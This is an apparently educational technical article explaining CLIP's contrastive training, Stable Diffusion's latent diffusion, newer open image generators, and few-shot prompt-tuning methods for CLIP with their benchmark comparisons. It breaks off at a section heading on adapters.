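# Adapting CLIP and Stable Diffusion: efficient tuning methods and what adapted models inherit

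## How CLIP and Stable Diffusion work as base models

CLIP and Stable Diffusion are neural networks that connect images with language. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a text matches an image. Stable Diffusion, which researchers in Munich released in 2022 with the companies Runway and Stability AI, generates an image from a written description. The developers of both published the weights, the learned numbers that determine what a network computes, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could run and alter the models. For instance, a laboratory can tune CLIP to sort its microscope images, and an illustrator can tune Stable Diffusion on a few drawings to reproduce a style.

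A base model is the pretrained network that tuning starts from. Tuning it for a particular task, subject or style produces an adapted model. An adapted model usually contains most or all of the base model's weights, so it can inherit the base model's weaknesses as well as its abilities. How much it inherits depends partly on which components the tuning changes.

### CLIP's two encoders and its loss

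CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can treat as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. Both encoders use the same space, so an image can be compared directly with a sentence.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's two encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The text that accompanied each image served as the supervision, so nobody labelled the images by hand.

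CLIP's developers first trained a network to predict each caption word by word. A simpler network that predicted which words occurred, ignoring their order, learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet (a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes) three times as fast. Replacing word prediction with matching images to their captions made learning another four times as fast.

That last task is the one CLIP uses. A training step takes a batch of N pairs, where N was 32,768. The encoders compute image embeddings $u_1, \dots, u_N$ and text embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_N$, all rescaled to length 1. The dot product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is then the cosine similarity of image i and text j: 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular. The batch gives N² similarities, of which N belong to true pairs. The contrastive loss is

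$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}} + \log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image i out of all N captions, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for caption i. Training adjusts both encoders to increase these probabilities. It also adjusts the scale s, which starts at about 14. Radford and colleagues capped s at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

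CLIP's contrastive loss depends on how similar an image is to its true caption relative to the other captions in the batch, so the cosine similarity of a matching pair need not be close to 1. In practice it is often only 0.2 or 0.3, and the similarities for wrong captions are not far below.

### From class names to a classifier

Zero-shot classification means sorting images into classes by comparing them with the class names, without labelled examples. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." and the text encoder turns the sentences into embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_K$. For a new image with embedding u, the probability of class k is

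$$p(k \mid u) = \frac{e^{s\,u\cdot v_k}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{s\,u\cdot v_c}}$$

If an image has cosine similarities of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.20 with the classes cat, lynx and teapot, multiplying by a scale of 100 gives 25, 24 and 20. A softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, so a difference of 0.01 in cosine similarity makes cat nearly three times as probable as lynx.

A small change can reverse that result. If the similarity with "cat" falls to 0.244 and the similarity with "lynx" rises to 0.246, the answer changes to lynx, with a probability of 0.55 against 0.45. If the two text embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, turning the image embedding by about 0.9 degrees in the right direction is enough for a tie. A different camera, a reworded prompt or a deliberate change to a few pixels can shift an embedding that far. This sensitivity also makes light tuning worthwhile,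 since a small correction in the right place can fix many wrong answers.

Mathematically, this is a linear classifier whose weights come from text. Radford and colleagues found that the wording of that text affects accuracy, partly because a label alone can be ambiguous: "crane" could be a bird or a building machine, and "boxer" a dog or an athlete. Using the template "A photo of a {label}" instead of the label alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5. Their best model reached 76.2%, the same as the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

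CLIP's zero-shot classifier did much worse on satellite images, tumour detection in lymph-node slides and counting objects. Averaged over 20 datasets, it matched a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings with four labelled examples per class. On a flower dataset and a satellite dataset, however, a linear classifier trained with only one example per class outperformed the zero-shot classifier.

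Radford and colleagues tried to combine class names with a few labelled images by penalising a few-shot classifier for differing from the weights derived from the class names. The settings that worked best often made the penalty so strong that the result was just the zero-shot classifier. They left the problem open, and much of the later work on few-shot adaptation (tuning with a few labelled examples per class, usually 1 to 16) is an attempt to solve it.

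### How Stable Diffusion turns noise into an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Once trained, it can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it bit by bit. Early models of this kind worked directly on pixels, so training the strongest ones often took between 150 and 1,000 days of GPU time. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the process into a compressed space, and Stable Diffusion applies their method.

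Stable Diffusion first compresses images with an autoencoder. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ shrinks an image $x$ to a smaller array $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, called the latent, and the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ reconstructs the image from $z$. In version 1, the encoder reduces height and width by a factor of 8, so a 512 × 512 image with three colour values per pixel (786,432 numbers) becomes a 64 × 64 grid with four values per cell (16,384 numbers). The autoencoder is trained separately, before the diffusion model, and discards detail that people barely notice. Tuning the diffusion model cannot restore detail that the decoder is unable to produce.

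Next comes noising. Training picks a random time step t and mixes the latent with random Gaussian noise ε:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The fixed number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so $z_t$ ranges from an almost clean latent to almost pure noise. A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives $z_t$, the step t and an encoded version $\tau(y)$ of the caption y, and has to work out which noise went in. The loss is the squared error of that guess:

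$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\varepsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Most ways of customising Stable Diffusion keep this loss and change only the images, the captions and the set of weights that may move.

In Stable Diffusion the network is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the latent grid in stages and then expands it again. Text enters it through cross-attention. Let $\varphi(z_t)$ be the U-Net's internal values at some layer, one vector per grid position, and $\tau(y)$ the encoded caption, one vector per token (a word or part of a word). Three learned matrices produce queries, keys and values:

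$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \quad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here d is the length of the key vectors. Each grid position compares its query with every token's key, and the softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. The position then receives the weighted average of the tokens' values. With the prompt "a red teapot on a table", the positions where the teapot is forming should give most of their weight to "teapot" and "red". The prompt affects the image only through $W_K$ and $W_V$, so these matrices are attractive to modify.

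Generation runs the process in reverse. A sampler starts from a random latent, asks the U-Net for the noise in it, removes part of that noise and repeats, often for about 50 steps, after which the decoder produces the pixels. One more device strengthens the effect of the prompt. In training the later version 1 checkpoints, the developers left out the caption 10% of the time, so the network also learned to denoise without a prompt. At each step the sampler computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

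$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{no text}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{text}} - \varepsilon_{\text{no text}})$$

A typical guidance weight w is 7.5.

### The link between the two models

Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoising network. Stable Diffusion version 1 instead uses the text encoder of CLIP's ViT-L/14 model and keeps it fixed, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group. Its denoising network, a U-Net with about 860 million weights, learned to generate images from the output of this 123-million-weight encoder, which OpenAI had trained for a different purpose.

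Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder. If the encoder gives two prompts nearly the same output, Stable Diffusion has little information to distinguish them, and an adapter trained on the U-Net will face the same limit. However, a weakness found in CLIP as a classifier won't necessarily appear in Stable Diffusion, because the two tasks use CLIP differently. Image generation doesn't use CLIP's image encoder, and the U-Net receives the text encoder's output for every token, whereas zero-shot classification uses one summary vector per sentence.

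### Why people adapt, and what they leave fixed

Most users cannot train such models from scratch. CLIP's largest Vision Transformer took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. CompVis reports that Stable Diffusion version 1 took 150,000 A100 processor hours to train on subsets of LAION, a public collection of web images. Prices have fallen since, but *Z-Image* (Alibaba's Z-Image Team, 2025) still reports 314,000 processor hours, or about $628,000, for the full training of an image generator designed to be cheap. Someone with sixteen labelled photographs per class, or five pictures of a dog, has neither the budget nor the data for this.

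Full fine-tuning updates all of the base model's weights on the new data. It is the most flexible approach, but it needs the most memory and storage. Training with Adam, a widely used optimiser, requires storing four numbers per weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, that is 16 bytes per weight, or about 14 gigabytes for Stable Diffusion's U-Net, not counting the memory for the images passing through it. Each adapted model must also be stored and shared as a complete copy of the network.

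Parameter-efficient tuning keeps the original weights $\theta_0$ fixed and trains a much smaller set of new parameters $\phi$, so the base model $f(x; \theta_0)$ becomes $f(x; \theta_0, \phi)$. The new parameters can be input vectors that replace a hand-written prompt, small modules between the layers, or the compact weight changes of LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The optimiser needs extra memory only for $\phi$, and users can keep one base model and swap small files containing different versions of $\phi$. Training can still be slow because the gradients have to pass through parts of the frozen network to reach $\phi$.

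Users can also apply a base model to a new task without training it. For example, they can write better prompts for zero-shot classification, or give an image generator reference pictures along with the prompt. This takes very little effort to try, but it is limited to what the base model can already do.

The choice of adaptation method affects what a model inherits. After parameter-efficient tuning, or with no training, the adapted model still runs the entire base model. Full fine-tuning could in principle overwrite a flaw, but it starts from the flawed weights, and training doesn't specifically target the ones responsible unless the new data exposes the problem.

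### Image-text encoders in 2026

CLIP's design has held up better than its weights. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, built on an earlier model, SigLIP, which had kept the two encoders but replaced the contrastive loss with a sigmoid loss. That loss treats every image-text combination in the batch as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L_{\text{sig}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(y_{ij}\,(s\,u_i\cdot v_j + b)\big)$$

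Here $y_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, b is a learned offset, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Tschannen and colleagues added a captioning task to this loss. For the last fifth of training, they also added two tasks that use only images. In the first, the encoder has to infer the features of a whole picture from a part of it, and in the second, it has to infer the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. The training data contained 10 billion images, with text in 109 languages.

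With the same encoder size and image resolution as CLIP (ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels), SigLIP 2 has a zero-shot accuracy of 78.2% on ImageNet, compared with CLIP's 68.3%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places, it scores 73.6%, compared with CLIP's 55.3%. The largest SigLIP 2 model reaches 85.0% on ImageNet.

Recent work examines how encoders represent the parts of an image. CLIP's loss compares whole images with whole captions, so nothing in it makes the embedding of a patch showing a dog's ear resemble the embedding of "ear". In *TIPSv2*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) were surprised to find that a student network trained to reproduce a teacher's patch embeddings matched patches to text much better than the teacher did. This led them to modify a common pretraining task, which hides some patches and computes the loss only on those, so that the loss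 also covers the visible patches. The resulting public encoders generally equal or beat other recent ones across 20 datasets.

Many people now use such encoders through multimodal language models, the chatbots that accept pictures. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how this works in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. A vision encoder turns the image into patch vectors, a small network converts these into the format of the language model's word vectors, and the language model processes them alongside the text. Qwen's developers first trained the encoder with a CLIP-style objective, then trained all three parts together on questions about images. The second stage is full fine-tuning of a CLIP-like base model on a very large scale.

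### Open image generators in 2026

Much research on adaptation still uses Stable Diffusion version 1, but much stronger base models are now available for generating images. In October 2026, Black Forest Labs, a German company founded by Rombach, Blattmann and other former members of the Munich group, released a 5.6-billion-parameter image generator with open weights. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (Black Forest Labs, 2026) describes two main versions, a fast one for producing images and a base checkpoint for fine-tuning, with support for LoRA training from the day of release. In a compressed format, the model runs on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory, but full fine-tuning would need about 90 gigabytes, using the estimate of 16 bytes per weight.

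A month earlier, Alibaba had released a 7-billion-parameter model that both generates and edits images (TechNode, *Alibaba's Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing*, 2026). TechNode calls the release open source, but Qwen lists the fast "Turbo" version under a research licence. More base models came out in November, including one from the Chinese company MiniMax (TechNode, *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights, says model can generate 4K images*, 2026) and a 6-billion-parameter model from Ant Group (TechNode, *Ant Group opens weights for Ming image model targeting design work*, 2026).

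These sizes reverse the trend of 2025, when the leading open models were becoming too large for home users. *Z-Image* lists the first Qwen-Image at 20 billion parameters, FLUX.2 at 32 billion and HunyuanImage 3.0 at 80 billion, and presents its own 6-billion-parameter model in response. Smaller base models take less compute to adapt, so more people can adapt them.

The new generators keep Rombach and colleagues' design of an autoencoder plus a latent denoiser, but replace most of the parts. A transformer replaces the U-Net, and many models also learn a different target, flow matching. Z-Image, for example, blends noise $x_0$ and image latent $x_1$ linearly, $x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$, and learns to predict the direction from noise to image, $x_1 - x_0$. This changes little for someone tuning the model, because the loss is still a squared error on a prediction made from a noisy latent.

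The change of text encoder matters more, because it reduces the dependence on CLIP. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, from 2024, still used CLIP. *DiT-Reward* (2026) lists that model's text encoders as CLIP's ViT-L/14, a larger open reproduction of CLIP, and the language model T5-XXL, all frozen. The first Qwen-Image used Qwen2.5-VL instead. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) explains that Qwen2.5-VL was chosen because its language and visual spaces are already aligned, it remains strong in language, and it accepts images as input, which editing requires. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a frozen Qwen3-VL, according to *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026).

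| Image generator | Text encoder | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | its own, 4 channels |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP bigG/14, T5-XXL | its own, 16 channels |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | from the video model Wan2.1, with a fine-tuned decoder |
| LongCat-Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | from FLUX.1-dev |
| Ovis-Image | Ovis2.5-2B | from FLUX.1-schnell |
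| Z-Image | Qwen3-4B | from FLUX |

The last four rows show how much the newer base models reuse from other models. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that uses FLUX.1-dev's transformer design and autoencoder, and *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes one that keeps a different FLUX autoencoder frozen throughout training. A defect in one of these shared parts could therefore appear in generators from unrelated companies, much as a defect in CLIP's text encoder could affect every model built on Stable Diffusion version 1.

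The newest models still use CLIP or its relatives, but in a different role. Z-Image's text encoder is a language model with no CLIP-style training. However, its developers discarded training pairs that scored poorly on CN-CLIP, a Chinese version of CLIP, and its editing variant processes reference images with SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes a similar CLIP filter on its training pairs. In these models, a blind spot in CLIP can affect which images the generator learns from, but CLIP does not process the prompt. Experiments that trace a fault to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion version 1 are therefore a reasonable guide to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which contains the same encoder, but a poor guide to Z-Image until someone repeats them on that model.

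## Prompt tuning for CLIP

On Caltech101, a collection of pictures of common objects, adding the word "a" before the class name in a prompt raises CLIP's accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. People first searched for good wordings by trial and error. Prompt tuning instead trains vectors that take the place of the words and leaves CLIP's weights fixed.

*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) brought this idea from language models to CLIP with a method called Context Optimization (CoOp). Most later methods are attempts to fix CoOp's main weakness, poor accuracy on classes outside the training set.

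### How CoOp learns a prompt

CLIP's text encoder doesn't work on letters. It looks up each token in a table of 49,152 entries and replaces it with a vector of 512 numbers. A person writing a prompt can only choose vectors from that table, but the encoder accepts any vector of the right length. CoOp therefore drops the words "a photo of a" and puts M free vectors in their place. The prompt for class k becomes

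$$t_k = [c_1, c_2, \dots, c_M, \text{name}_k]$$

where $\text{name}_k$ stands for the ordinary vectors of the class name. All classes share the same context vectors $c_1, \dots, c_M$.

The frozen text encoder turns the prompt for each class $k$ into an embedding $v_k$, and the frozen image encoder turns a labelled training image into an embedding $u$. CLIP's usual softmax over the scaled similarities $s\,u\cdot v_k$ then gives a probability $p_k$ for each class. If the correct class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss for the image is $L = -\log p_y$, which is small when the model gives that class a high probability.

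Training has to work out how each context vector should move to reduce this loss. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_m} = s\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]\big)\,J_{k,m}^{\top}\,u$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and the matrix $J_{k,m}$ describes how the embedding $v_k$ shifts when $c_m$ shifts. Suppose an image shows a lynx, and CLIP assigns it probabilities of 0.73 for cat, 0.27 for lynx and 0.005 for teapot. The factors in brackets are then 0.73, −0.73 and 0.005. A training step pushes the "lynx" embedding towards the image and the "cat" embedding away from it, about equally hard, and hardly pushes the "teapot" embedding. However, it can move the "lynx" and "cat" embeddings only by changing context vectors that both prompts share.

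The gradient reaches those vectors by backpropagation through the whole text encoder, and it doesn't have to pass through the image encoder. The text encoder's weights don't change, but they determine $J_{k,m}$, so what CLIP learned about language in pretraining affects every update.

With M = 16, CoOp trains 16 × 512 = 8,192 parameters, which fit in a 32-kilobyte file. That is roughly 0.005% of the about 150 million weights in CLIP's ViT-B/16 model. Training takes more compute than one might expect for so few parameters, because every step runs the text encoder on every class name. Afterwards, a user can compute the class embeddings once, store them, and classify images as fast as with a hand-written prompt.

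Zhou and colleagues tested CoOp on 11 datasets, using the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Two labelled images per class were enough to beat hand-written prompts on average. With 16 per class, the average gain was about 15 points, and the gains exceeded 45 points on EuroSAT (satellite images) and 20 points on DTD (textures). Plain CLIP does badly on these specialised images, which left a lot of room for improvement.

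Each class can also have its own context vectors, which helped on some fine-grained datasets. This takes 819,200 numbers for 100 classes and doesn't help with a class that has no training images. Whether shared or class-specific, the learned vectors don't correspond to readable words, so reading a learned prompt won't reveal a backdoor that an attacker has planted in it.

### The test on new classes

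A hand-written prompt works for any class name. To find out whether a learned prompt does too, the same group designed the base-to-new (or base-to-novel) test in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022). They split the classes of each of the 11 datasets into two equal halves, trained on 16 images per class from the "base" half, and measured accuracy on each half separately. For the "new" half, they kept the learned context and inserted the new class names.

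The usual summary is the harmonic mean of base accuracy B and new accuracy N:

$$H = \frac{2BN}{B+N}$$

It lies closer to the lower of the two, so a method cannot score well by sacrificing one half.

With the ViT-B/16 encoder, CLIP without tuning averaged 69.34% on base classes and 74.22% on new ones, so the new classes happen to be easier. CoOp raised base accuracy to 82.69% but lowered new accuracy to 63.22%, 11 points below CLIP. Training therefore did not improve the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which was 71.70 for CLIP and 71.66 for CoOp. On DTD, CoOp lowered new-class accuracy from 59.90% to 41.18%.

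This is ordinary overfitting. EuroSAT has ten classes, and the five base classes provide only 80 training images, while even the short context of 4 vectors that Zhou and colleagues used here has 2,048 trainable parameters. The loss depends only on how well the context separates the base classes, so training can make the context worse for the other class names without increasing the loss. CoOp reached 92.19% on EuroSAT's base classes but 54.74% on its new ones, where plain CLIP reached 64.05%.

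The test somewhat favors plain CLIP because people had adjusted the hand-written prompts by hand using all the classes, including the "new" ones. The "new" classes were left out of prompt tuning, but CLIP had probably seen most of them in pretraining. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) reports that few-shot scores fall once CLIP has unlearned the target classes.

### CoCoOp's image-dependent prompt

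Zhou and colleagues attributed the failure to the fixed context and proposed one that changes with each image. Their method, CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization), adds a small network that turns the image embedding $u$ into a vector $\pi(u)$ of 512 numbers. CoCoOp then adds this vector to each context vector $c_m$, giving $c_m + \pi(u)$. The network reduces the embedding's 512 numbers to 32, then expands them back to 512. The network and 4 context vectors together have 34,816 trainable parameters.

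CoCoOp averaged 80.47% on base classes and 71.69% on new ones, with a harmonic mean of 75.83. That is about 2 points lower than CoOp on base classes but more than 8 points higher on new ones. CoCoOp's extra parameters don't explain the gain, since on ImageNet a CoOp prompt with 60 vectors, which has almost as many parameters as CoCoOp, did worse than the usual 4-vector prompt.

In a more realistic test, the model must choose among base and new classes together, as it would if a user added categories to a working classifier. Plain CLIP scored 65.22% on this test, CoOp 65.55% and CoCoOp 69.13%.

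On new classes alone, however, CoCoOp still did worse than plain CLIP on 7 of the 11 datasets. It is also too slow for most uses, because it generates new prompts for each image and the text encoder then has to process every class name again. In later timings on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, CoOp processed 1,344 images per second and CoCoOp processed 15. Ten passes over the training data took about 10 minutes with CoOp and 40 with CoCoOp.

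### Prompts inside the image encoder

CoOp and CoCoOp adjust only the text side. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (2022) applies the same idea to a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes one vector per patch. For a 224 × 224 image, ViT-B/16 has 196 patch vectors and one summary vector. Visual prompt tuning adds to this sequence a few trainable vectors that don't correspond to any part of the image. They exchange information with the patch vectors in the attention layers, so they can change what the frozen encoder extracts.

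The shallow version adds vectors only at the first layer. The deep version adds a separate set at each layer and discards the outputs at the prompt positions before the next layer. Deep prompts usually work better on plain vision models, but *Progressive Visual Prompt Learning with Contrastive Feature Re-formation* (2023) found them much harder to train in models like CLIP. Each layer learns its prompts independently, the random starting values disturb the encoder's output, and the result depends heavily on the training settings.

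Visual prompts also add computation. In training, the gradient has to pass through the image encoder, which CoOp avoids, and even after training the encoder has to process the extra vectors with every image. *Do We Really Need a Large Number of Visual Prompts?* (2023) notes that the method saves memory in training but that computation grows with the number of vectors. With only four vectors, the increase is negligible.

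*MaPLe* (2022) adds prompts to both encoders. It learns text prompts at several layers and computes the image prompts from them with a trained linear map at each layer, called a coupling function. Gradients from the image encoder therefore also update the text prompts, so the two encoders adapt jointly.

Nearly all of MaPLe's 3.55 million parameters are in its maps, which convert 512-number text vectors into 768-number image vectors. Each of the nine layers has its own map, with about 394,000 weights. The maps don't add to the computation needed to classify each image, because the image prompts are the same for every image and a user can compute them once. MaPLe averaged 82.28% on base classes and 75.14% on new ones. Its average on new classes was about a point above plain CLIP's, whereas CoOp and CoCoOp had both scored below plain CLIP.

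### PromptSRC's penalty for leaving the pretrained features

CoCoOp changed what the prompts depend on, and MaPLe changed where they go. Khattak, Wasim and colleagues (2023) changed the loss instead in *Self-regulating Prompts*, after noticing that prompts do worse on new classes the longer they train on the base classes, even though CLIP's weights stay frozen. Stopping early helps, but lowers accuracy on the base classes.

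Their method, PromptSRC, trains four text prompts and four image prompts in each of the first nine layers, with no coupling between them. That is 9 × 4 × (512 + 768) = 46,080 numbers. During training, it computes every embedding twice, once with the prompts and once without, and penalises the difference. If a tilde marks the prompted version, the loss for one image of class y is

$$L = -\log \tilde p_y + 10\,\lVert \tilde u - u\rVert_1 + 25\,\lVert \tilde v_y - v_y\rVert_1 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p, p)$$

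The two middle terms add up the absolute differences between the prompted and original embeddings, one for the image and the other for its class name. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the prompted model's class probabilities move away from plain CLIP's. Khattak and colleagues averaged 60 hand-written templates to get the original text embedding, so that a single odd wording would not determine the target. They also averaged the prompts from different stages of training, giving the most weight to those from the middle stages.

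Without these additions, the same prompts scored 84.21% on base classes and 71.79% on new ones. The penalty alone raised new-class accuracy to 75.38% and left base accuracy unchanged. Adding the averaging and the templates brought base accuracy to 84.26% and new-class accuracy to 76.10%, for a harmonic mean of 79.97%. Replacing the absolute difference in the penalty with a squared difference or cosine similarity had little effect.

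CLIP's developers tried a similar penalty in 2021, but it often left them with just the zero-shot classifier. In PromptSRC, the base classes improve by 15 points even with the penalty. This is probably because prompts can fit a few hundred images in many ways, and the penalty favors one that changes the model's other behavior as little as possible.

PromptSRC also takes little compute. Training took 13.1 minutes in the SUN397 comparison, against 12.0 for the same prompts without the additions. Both versions classify 1,380 images per second because the second set of embeddings is needed only in training.

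### Three methods from 2026

The newest methods still hold prompts close to plain CLIP. *MMLoP* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this with as few parameters as possible. PromptSRC stores a layer's four text prompts as a 4 × 512 table of independently learned numbers. MMLoP writes the table as the product of a column of 4 numbers and a row of 512, so all four prompts are multiples of a single vector. The image prompts use the same column of 4 with their own row of 768. MMLoP therefore learns 1,284 numbers per layer, or about 11,500 in total.

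MMLoP adds a penalty much like PromptSRC's and a step called uniform drift correction. The correction computes how far the prompts have moved each class's text embedding, then subtracts the average shift over all classes. A shift that all classes share does little to tell them apart, but it can carry a bias from the base classes over to new class names. The low-rank prompts alone reached a harmonic mean of 77.06. Adding the penalty raised that to 78.78, the correction to 79.20, and the shared column to 79.70.

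Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold*, go further in tying the model to its starting point. Their method, ManiPT, adds the original and the prompted embedding and rescales the sum to length 1:

$$u_{\text{final}} = \frac{u + \tilde u}{\lVert u + \tilde u\rVert}$$

It treats the text embeddings the same way. Both vectors have length 1, so their sum points halfway between them. If the prompts turn an embedding by 10 degrees, the classifier therefore moves by only 5. A penalty then pulls the final image embeddings towards plain CLIP's. For class names, the penalty's target is an average over descriptions that a language model wrote for each class.

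ManiPT averaged 85.82% on base classes and 78.67% on new ones, a harmonic mean of 82.09. The harmonic mean was still 81.42 when ordinary templates replaced the language model's descriptions. ManiPT needs both the original and the prompted embedding of every image at inference as well as in training, which adds a delay that Yang and colleagues describe as slight.

*Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (Sang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) pulls CoOp's class embeddings towards short descriptive phrases, such as "dense tree canopy" for the class "forest" in EuroSAT. When classifying, the method also mixes in 10% of the score from the phrases alone. Compared with CoOp, the harmonic mean rose by 2.9 points on EuroSAT and 0.6 on DTD, and fell by 0.1 on OxfordPets, a set of cat and dog breeds. The result for pets is unsurprising, since the phrases there came from a template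 and ones like "Siamese cat texture" add little to the class name.

The gain on EuroSAT depends on the mixing. With the penalty but no mixing, the harmonic mean was 66.3, against 66.0 for CoOp. Sang and colleagues used 4 images per class, their own division of the classes and mostly a single training run, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Method | Year | Base | New | Harmonic mean |
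|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 2021 | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 |
| CoOp | 2021 | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 |
| CoCoOp | 2022 | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 |
| MaPLe | 2022 | 82.28 | 75.14 | 78.55 |
| PromptSRC | 2023 | 84.26 | 76.10 | 79.97 |
| MMLoP | 2026 | 83.79 | 75.98 | 79.70 |
| ManiPT | 2026 | 85.82 | 78.67 | 82.09 |

All of these figures are averages over the same 11 datasets, with 16 images per class and the ViT-B/16 encoder.

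### Are the recent gains large?

MMLoP uses a quarter of PromptSRC's parameters but does not improve accuracy. Ghiasvand and colleagues report 79.70 for MMLoP and 79.62 for PromptSRC, and three other methods in their comparison score higher than MMLoP. PromptSRC's own paper reports 79.97, which is also higher. The reduction in parameters seems to have little practical use. At four bytes per parameter, it shrinks a file from 184 kilobytes to 46, while the model's frozen weights take up about 600 megabytes. Training still has to run both encoders.

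The evidence for ManiPT is stronger. It scores 2.1 points higher than PromptSRC and 0.8 points higher than LLaMP, the best earlier method in its comparison. On new classes, it makes about a tenth fewer errors than PromptSRC.

Such leads are harder to trust because laboratories report different results for CoOp itself, and a new method's lead depends a lot on which result it is compared with. *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* (Cui, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists CoOp's harmonic mean as 74.60, about 3 points above the 71.66 in the table. On a set of aircraft photographs, *Plug-and-play Class-aware Knowledge Injection for Prompt Learning with Visual-Language Model* (2026) gives 35.0 for CoOp, with a spread of 0.5, while the original figure was 28.75. Training length could explain much of these differences, because new-class accuracy falls as training continues.

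Results are also sometimes miscopied between papers. In a separate test, where models are trained on ImageNet and evaluated on the other ten datasets, Yang and colleagues list MaPLe at 66.50%, while Khattak and colleagues list it at 66.30%. Nearly all of the difference comes from one entry, which is 95.53 in Yang and colleagues' table and 93.53 in Khattak and colleagues'.

The average also gives a lot of weight to small datasets. EuroSAT's five new classes count as much as ImageNet's 500. ManiPT beats PromptSRC by almost 10 points on EuroSAT's new classes, which accounts for about a third of its average lead on new classes. On ImageNet, its lead in harmonic mean is 1.2 points. The gain looks real but modest for three years of work, and some of it may come from researchers choosing designs that did well on these 11 datasets.

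Many users don't need to recognize new classes. A laboratory sorting microscope images into eight known types, for example, can label examples of all eight. Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested the methods on the same classes they were trained on, and the ranking changed. With 16 images per class, plain CLIP averaged 65.1%, CoOp 80.0%, CoCoOp 75.4%, MaPLe 78.6% and MMLoP 81.5%. CoOp, the oldest tuning method, beat two of its successors and came within 1.5 points of MMLoP, the newest. With 4 images per class, MMLoP's lead over CoOp grew to 3.5 points, so the penalties do seem to help when labels are scarce.

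Using a better base model raises accuracy more than any of these refinements. Ghiasvand and colleagues list 2SFS, a few-shot method, at 80.20 with ViT-B/16. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 84.1 for the same method with the larger ViT-L/14. That paper also re-ran older prompt methods on PE-Core, a newer image-text encoder from Meta, where CoOp scored 85.1 and PromptSRC 88.2. CoOp dates from 2021, yet with PE-Core it scores higher than the best 2026 method in the table does with the older encoder.

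CoOp also lowers accuracy on new classes, those without training images, when the encoder is PE-Core, but by less than with CLIP. Accuracy falls from 85.8% zero-shot to 81.3%, a loss of 4.5 points compared with CLIP's 11. Two other methods improve slightly on PE-Core's zero-shot accuracy. PromptSRC reaches 86.3%, a gain of 0.5 points, and KgCoOp, a 2023 method that penalises learned prompts for moving away from hand-written ones, reaches 86.8%, a gain of 1 point.

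## Adapters and low-rank updates for CLIP

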